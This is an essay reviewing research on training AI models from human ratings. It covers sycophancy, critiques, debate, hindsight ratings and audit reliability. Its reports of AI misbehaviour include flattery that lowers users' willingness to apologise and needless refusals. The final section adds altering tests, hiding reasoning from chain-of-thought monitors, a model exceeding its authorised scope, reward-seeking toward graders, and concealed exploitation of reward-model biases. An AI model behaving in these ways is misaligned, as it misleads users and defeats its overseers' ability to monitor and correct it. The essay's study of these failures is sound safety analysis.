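Clicks show that people like agreement, but not whether it harms them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both. They first gave 11 leading models three collections of prompts and counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of general requests for advice, and the models did so 48% more. When readers of a Reddit forum had voted that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature.

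The paper summarises this as models affirming users 49% more often than people do. The figure is best read as percentage points, since it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a relative increase over the Reddit readers' rate of zero is undefined. On that reading, the models endorsed about 87% of actions in the general requests. The rates also exclude replies that took no explicit stand. For general advice, the typical model took an explicit stand in only 885 of 3,027 cases.

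The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma posted on Reddit, where readers had found the writer at fault, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. All participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

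| Experiment | Participants | "In the right", flattering minus critical | Willingness to repair, flattering minus critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply from the model, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to use the flattering model again. If developers had used those ratings as a reward, they would have trained the model to give replies that make users less likely to apologise.

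Participants were randomly assigned to the replies, so the difference between the replies caused these average effects. It is less clear how much of the effect came from flattery, because the study had no neutral reply and criticism may have made people humbler than they would have been with no advice. In the live chats nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. The dilemmas with a verdict from readers are better evidence of distorted judgement, if one accepts the readers' norms. Cheng and colleagues checked these verdicts against those of other online judges and got similar results.

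The experiment with labels comes close to the information test. Participants who believed that an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much. That counts against warning labels as a remedy, but it does not show that information is useless, because a label doesn't tell readers whether the advice is sound. Many participants described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", and those who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly affected. At least part of their approval therefore seems to rest on a mistaken belief that the model is objective. A direct test would be to tell half of the participants that the model also sides with half of the people whom readers find at fault, and then ask for the rating again.

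### Whether it is paternalistic to discount what users like

A developer who ignores a thumbs-up because the user should not have liked the reply seems to be overriding an adult's choice. Han and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary RLHF pursues preferences defined by researchers instead of those of the people who use the model. Annotators' guidelines are somebody's opinion, and developers can be too stern. Nie and colleagues tracked needless refusals and preaching, among other faults. Refusals of harmless requests fell from over 20% of replies to users to under 5% over the course of the project. A company that dismissed every complaint about refusals or preaching as a wish for flattery would have served its users worse.

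In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that might lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not their own, or to actions at odds with their values. They argue that even an assistant that replaces a user's values with better ones takes something from that user. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs-ups than usual. This may be because short-term approval is a poor guide, or because many people want to defer to someone else.

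The charge of paternalism is weak when more information would change the user's verdict. A user who learns that the booking failed is still free to praise the assistant. The charge also doesn't apply to harm that falls on others. In the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, the friend who never receives an apology did not rate the assistant's response.

A developer can decline to train on a user's thumbs-up without refusing that user's requests. Someone who wants encouragement can still ask for it and get it, but training on their thumbs-up changes the replies that other people receive, including those who want a frank opinion. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the failed update, notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. That supports letting users choose the model's manner openly rather than inferring one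 manner for everybody from their clicks.

Users sometimes later agree with the developer that an output they approved harmed them. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages drafted by the AI and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". Approval was lower than usual in conversations showing that users had already acted on the AI's scripts or adopted its value judgements. Discounting the earlier thumbs-up in such cases respects the judgement users reached in hindsight. However, users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings, presumably because they still did not know the beliefs were false.

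That leaves people who know all the relevant facts, harm nobody else and never regret their choice. The man who reads his companion's stories until three in the morning may be one of them, and if he is, the objection succeeds. The developer can remind him of the time, but has no more right than he has to decide how he should spend the night.

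## Better-equipped judges and judgements kept out of training

Many of the people who approved bad outputs in these experiments would have rejected them with better information. Developers can give judges this information before they decide, for instance by having another model point out faults or simulate what happens next. They can also keep some judgements out of training, so they still have a fair test of the outputs when training ends.

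### Critiques written by a model

Confirming a fault is often easier than finding one. A reader who would miss a wrong date in a long summary can check it quickly once a comment points to it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. Labellers then listed every flaw they could find in a set of summaries. For half of the summaries, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

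Some summaries contained a flaw that a human writer had deliberately made hard to detect. Labellers found it 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them. For summaries written by the model, critiques raised the share in which labellers found any flaw from 54% to 78%. Labellers who see a long list of complaints might accept false ones, so the writers of the misleading summaries checked the criticisms that labellers submitted. They considered 71% valid when labellers had seen critiques and 73% when they had not. Labellers with critiques therefore submitted more criticisms of about the same quality, but they still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

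Saunders and colleagues also compared their models' ability to detect a flawed summary with their ability to explain the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap between the two abilities did not clearly narrow. The models probably still detected flaws that their critiques left out, so the critiques could not help a judge find those flaws.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to Python code written by ChatGPT. Their critic, CriticGPT, learned from people's rankings of critiques, which brings back the original problem, since a judge who can't find a bug may not be able to tell whether a critique has found it. The researchers got round this by planting bugs:

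1. A contractor edits a program to insert a subtle bug and writes down what it is. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three tries.
2. The same contractor, who now knows the answer, ranks several critiques of the altered program.
3. A reward model learns from the rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic against it.
4. When the finished critic reviews a program, a search goes through 28 possible critiques and balances the reward model's score against the number of problems raised.

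CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know certain software libraries.

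The critic also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. When contractors edited its comments, the resulting reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own and contained fewer false alarms. False alarms can undo the benefit of the critiques. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good programs and 95% of programs with a hidden fault, so that selection favours the faulty ones. If critiques expose 40% of the faults the judge would have missed, only 57% of faulty programs pass. If false alarms also lead the judge to reject a tenth of the good programs it would have approved, 81% of good programs still pass and selection now favours them. If false alarms lead it to reject half of them, only 45% pass and selection favours the faulty programs again.

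One result from the study is less impressive than it looks. The critic reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of such answers. But the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, its 24% would amount to 6% of the whole set. Even then, the critic would have saved raters time by showing them where to look.

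Neither study trained a policy on judgements that people made with the help of critiques. McAleese and colleagues considered that test too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs leads to better policies. But they note that a critic may replace some human biases with consistent ones of its own. An optimiser could then learn to produce the faults that the critic regularly misses.

The most recent figures come from *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), which summarises trials at two 2026 conferences, STOC and ICML, in which authors received comments from a Google reviewing tool. Of the participants, 92.1% found the comments helpful, but this measures only approval, and authors may have liked a tool that missed their worst mistakes. The more informative figure is the 35.4% of theory-paper authors who found gaps that needed over an hour to fix, since polite phrasing alone is unlikely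 to make someone spend that long on a proof.

### Two advisers who disagree

A judge who hears from only one model depends on that model to mention the evidence against its own answer. In a debate, a second model argues for the other answer and gains by bringing up that evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using the QuALITY reading questions, which Wen and colleagues also used.

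The judges saw a question, two possible answers and a transcript of at most 900 words, but not the story itself. In the transcript, models that had read the story argued over three rounds. The models could quote from the story, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. In the version with one adviser, the model had to defend the wrong answer half of the time.

| What the judge had | People's accuracy | Language models' accuracy |
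|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

In earlier tests, people who could read the story scored 89% on similar questions, so debate closed most of the accuracy gap between them and the judges, who could not read it.

Khan and colleagues also used best-of-n to select the arguments that a simulated judge rated most persuasive. As the arguments became more persuasive, judges became less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate with two debaters. The single-adviser result agrees with what Wen and colleagues found after training on approval. Selection improved the arguments for right answers more than those for wrong ones, even when the final judge was a model whose preferences were not used in the selection.

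This is one of the few experiments in which optimising for approval made judges better at finding the truth. However, all the judges in this part were language models. Selection was also mild, since picking the best of 16 changes the arguments far less than reinforcement learning often does. Debaters trained for thousands of steps might find ways of winning that are unrelated to the story.

Debate also depends heavily on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them a debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way of knowing. A dispute about whether a bridge will hold or a company will fail has no text to check each claim against. The debaters' skill matters too, because an earlier experiment of the same kind with language models as debaters had found no benefit. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the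 model defending the right one had picked weak quotations. Letting the judges ask questions between rounds did not help.

The human judges were more accurate when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which judges were at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. That implies an accuracy of roughly 77% on the rest. A developer could train on the confident verdicts and send the other questions to someone who has read the story.

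### Ratings given after the consequences

A customer who rates a shop assistant at the end of a conversation is rating a prediction, because the product has not arrived yet. If the assistant can make the customer expect too much, it gets a better rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to break this link by showing raters a simulated outcome before they gave a rating. They used the same kind of artificial shop as in *Machine Bullshit*, where only the assistant sees the products' features.

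In simplified form, the two ratings measure

immediate value = Σ b(o) · U(o)

hindsight value = Σ P(o) · U(o)

where U(o) is how good the outcome o is for the customer, and b(o) is the probability the customer gives it after the conversation. P(o) is the probability that a simulator gives it, knowing what the customer chose but not what the assistant said. Suppose a customer needs an 8K screen and no product has one. Buying a suitable screen at the best price is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. An assistant that falsely claims a product has 8K, and leaves the customer 90% sure of it, earns an immediate value of 0.8. An honest assistant earns 0. In hindsight the false claim is worth −1, so honesty wins.

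A large language model played the customers and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each type of shop or service. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two assistants. The first was trained on immediate ratings, and the second on ratings given after the customer had learned whether the purchase met their requirement. Each person rated their assistant from 1 to 5, once straight after deciding and again after learning the outcome.

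| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the assistants on immediate ratings would have found them equally good. The improvement carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for invented facts, the model trained on hindsight ratings scored 0.50, up from 0.44 before training, while the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43.

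Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even with an inaccurate simulator, because what the assistant tells the customer cannot change the simulator's predictions. That removes the reward for raising false hopes. The assistant can still steer customers towards whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator predicts that every cheap television will last ten years, training will favour recommending them, and raters who see the simulated outcome will approve.

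In the study with people, those who bought nothing learned nothing further, so they could not use their second rating to penalise an assistant that had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. The shop is also an easy case because a single fact settles whether the purchase succeeded. To correct flattering advice about a quarrel in the same way, a simulator would have to predict how the friend would react, perhaps months later, to not getting an apology. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need more adaptable simulation.

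### What expertise and time can buy

Some work is hard to judge even with a critique or a debate, because few people know what a good answer would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used judges who had that knowledge. They gave the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers to AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit and computing time for experiments. The agents had to write papers good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

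Both were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, but the authors objected to their judgement. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. The corresponding paper's author called this a kind of "proof by example". A reviewer who had never worked on the question might have mistaken the conclusion for a careful negative result.

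Automatic reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws while the agents were still working. But they put the most serious objections in long lists alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Expertise seems to have helped the authors more in judging which flaws were fatal to the paper than in spotting them.

The experiment included no good papers for comparison. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but both drafts were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether it recognises quality or rejects everything. The human reviews raise the same doubt to a lesser degree, because the authors knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. An experiment repeated with a different model and agent software produced similar failures, but nobody blind-scored a human newcomer's attempt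 at the same questions.

Reviewers with less time rely on quicker signs of quality. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that academic reviewers have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought, and should stop now that anyone can generate good prose. The agents' papers only partly fit this argument, because both authors found them dense and hard to follow, even after the researchers had asked for a more readable version. But prose is easy to train for, so if reviewers' scores became a reward, the writing would probably improve long before the choice of experiments did.

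Reviewing each paper this way took days of work by one of the few people who had already studied the question, so the study covers only two.

### More work than people can review

Most organisations have the opposite problem, with far too much output for anyone to spend days studying each piece. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 to double output with AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before they merge it into the shared code.

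The company reached the goal in ten months. By April 2026 it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. About 90% of the pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
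| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled. People therefore handled the extra work mainly in this way or by leaving it to automated reviewers.

Two common measures of quality hardly moved. The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality because it is the reviewers' approval rate, and the reviewing had changed. Reviewers who stop reading pull requests can approve the same share of them while letting through more bad work.

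Reverts are better evidence because they depend on what happens after the merge. They still require somebody to notice the fault and decide to undo the change:

revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of those faults that someone finds and reverts

The revert rate can stay at 1% while the share of changes with a serious fault doubles from 2% to 4%, if overworked staff find and revert only a quarter of the faulty changes instead of half. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change and found no excess, but they could not tell whether a fix concerned the same file.

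The flat rates are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI-written changes had regularly broken the product in ways customers noticed at once, reverts would almost certainly have risen. The rates cannot rule out security holes nobody has exploited yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. To look for these problems, the company could draw a random sample of merged changes from before and after June 2025, remove the dates and labels, and pay experienced engineers to spend a day on each. A few hundred changes would be enough to detect a large difference.

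Reviewers also check less when they expect few errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), simulated reviewers received draft client briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, every reviewer looked up at least one figure and no error reached the client. When told the rate was 3%, reviewers checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Every reviewer who looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure corrected it. People may behave differently, but a similar effect would make it harder to rely on human review of a steadily improving model, because reviewers would trust the model more as its remaining errors became harder to see.

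### Why a check wears out

Suppose that a safe model passes an audit 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. A pass is informative because safe models pass more often:

odds of safety after a pass = odds before × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)

If the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, a pass raises the chance that it is safe to 83%.

Now suppose that the developer reacts to a failure by retraining the model and running the audit again. If every retrained version is equally unsafe, the chance that at least one of five passes is

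1 − (1 − 0.20)⁵ = 0.67

and with ten attempts it is 89%. An outsider who hears only that a model has passed, and doesn't know that there were up to five attempts, learns much less than before. Starting again from even odds, the chance of safety is now about 60% instead of 83%. The audit itself has not changed. To keep the overall risk at 20% across five attempts, each audit would have to pass no more than 4.4% of unsafe models.

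In this example the developer only repeats the audit. The problem is worse if the retraining uses the results, for instance by adding the failed questions to the training data. The model then learns to pass whether or not it becomes safer. If an unsafe model's chance of passing rises from 20% to 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% over the five attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 98%. Once every model passes, a pass gives no information about safety, and the audit has become another proxy.

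Retraining can also repair the fault. If each retrained version has a 50% chance of being safe, 83% of the versions that pass are safe, however many attempts came before. If the chance is 5%, only 20% of those that pass are safe. A developer who wants a late pass to count as evidence of safety therefore needs evidence that the repair works, from a source other than the audit that prompted it.

Favourable reviews can be selected without anyone intending it. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to consult several automatic reviewers, one of which was more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Selection is also possible with human peer review. When the organisers of a leading conference had two committees review the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected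 on a second run. A company can therefore make a weak system look capable by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only those that get in.

Several precautions help an audit stay reliable when a developer uses it repeatedly. The developer can decide in advance how many audits to allow and publish the number it has used. A separate team can hold the questions and report only pass or fail, which tells the developer much less about how to pass than a list of failures would. Requiring two different audits also helps if their errors are independent. An unsafe model that passes each audit 20% of the time passes both only 4% of the time, and has an 18% chance of passing both at least once in five attempts. If both audits miss the same problems, the second adds little, as with panels of similar judges.

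*Counting the Bandages* suggests that anyone who wants to stop reviewing a type of work should first see about 3/q clean audits in a row, where q is the error rate they are willing to accept. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 300 audits. If the true error rate were q, a run that long would be clean only about 5% of the time. The count should restart after retraining, because retraining changes the system that produced the record.

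### Whole models, and models that anticipate the grader

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope that people had authorised. OpenAI acted as a gatekeeper for a whole model instead of for single outputs, and its tests found the problem before release.

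OpenAI may well be right to train the next version on the situations in which this one overstepped, but good behaviour in those situations would then show mainly that the training had worked. Evidence that the new version respects limits in general would have to come from situations that nobody had used in training or in choosing between versions, and readers would need to know how many versions had been tested.

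A model's written reasoning can also serve as held-out evidence. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI reports that reading this *chain of thought* has been an effective way to detect misbehaviour. A model might write, for example, that it will alter a test to make its program pass. If a grader penalised such sentences during training, the model could learn to stop altering tests, or just to stop writing about it, and a monitor reading the reasoning could not tell which had happened. OpenAI says it therefore aims to keep automated graders from scoring the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

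OpenAI has not always kept judgements of its models' reasoning out of training. During some of the training of recent models, graders whose scores fed into the reward had read the reasoning, as discussed in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI investigated and said that its evidence made it less worried about these particular incidents, though it would expect the reasoning to become less revealing under enough pressure. The outside reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. One wrongly connected input is enough to bring a held-out judgement into training by accident, so keeping it out depends on ordinary engineering.

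A model may also behave well because it has worked out what a grader rewards. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, because a model seeking the grader's approval then acts exactly like one pursuing the intended goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a simpler case from a video game, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right.

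The full study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. To separate the two explanations, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained it further on invented documents in which the grader's preference conflicted with what users or developers wanted, then measured whose preference the model followed. According to the summary in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, they applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved partway through a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. These versions often followed the grader's preference on coding and alignment tasks, and did so more as the run went on.

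That does not show how released models behave, because they also go through safety training. But it weakens one argument for audits, that a model cannot have adapted to questions it has never seen. A model that infers what graders want can adapt to new questions too, if it recognises them as a test. Auditors can respond by making tests hard to distinguish from ordinary use and by including cases where the answer a grader would seem to want is wrong.

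Auditors can also be tested on models with known faults. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which four teams of people investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Because the organisers knew how the model had been trained, they could see which techniques worked, and methods from the game later informed audits of models intended for release. Sheshadri and colleagues built another such model so that others could repeat the exercise. With enough of these models, auditors could estimate how often they miss an unsafe one, a rate that the example above had to assume was 20%. The estimate may be too low, because planted faults can be easier to find than faults that arise unnoticed in training.
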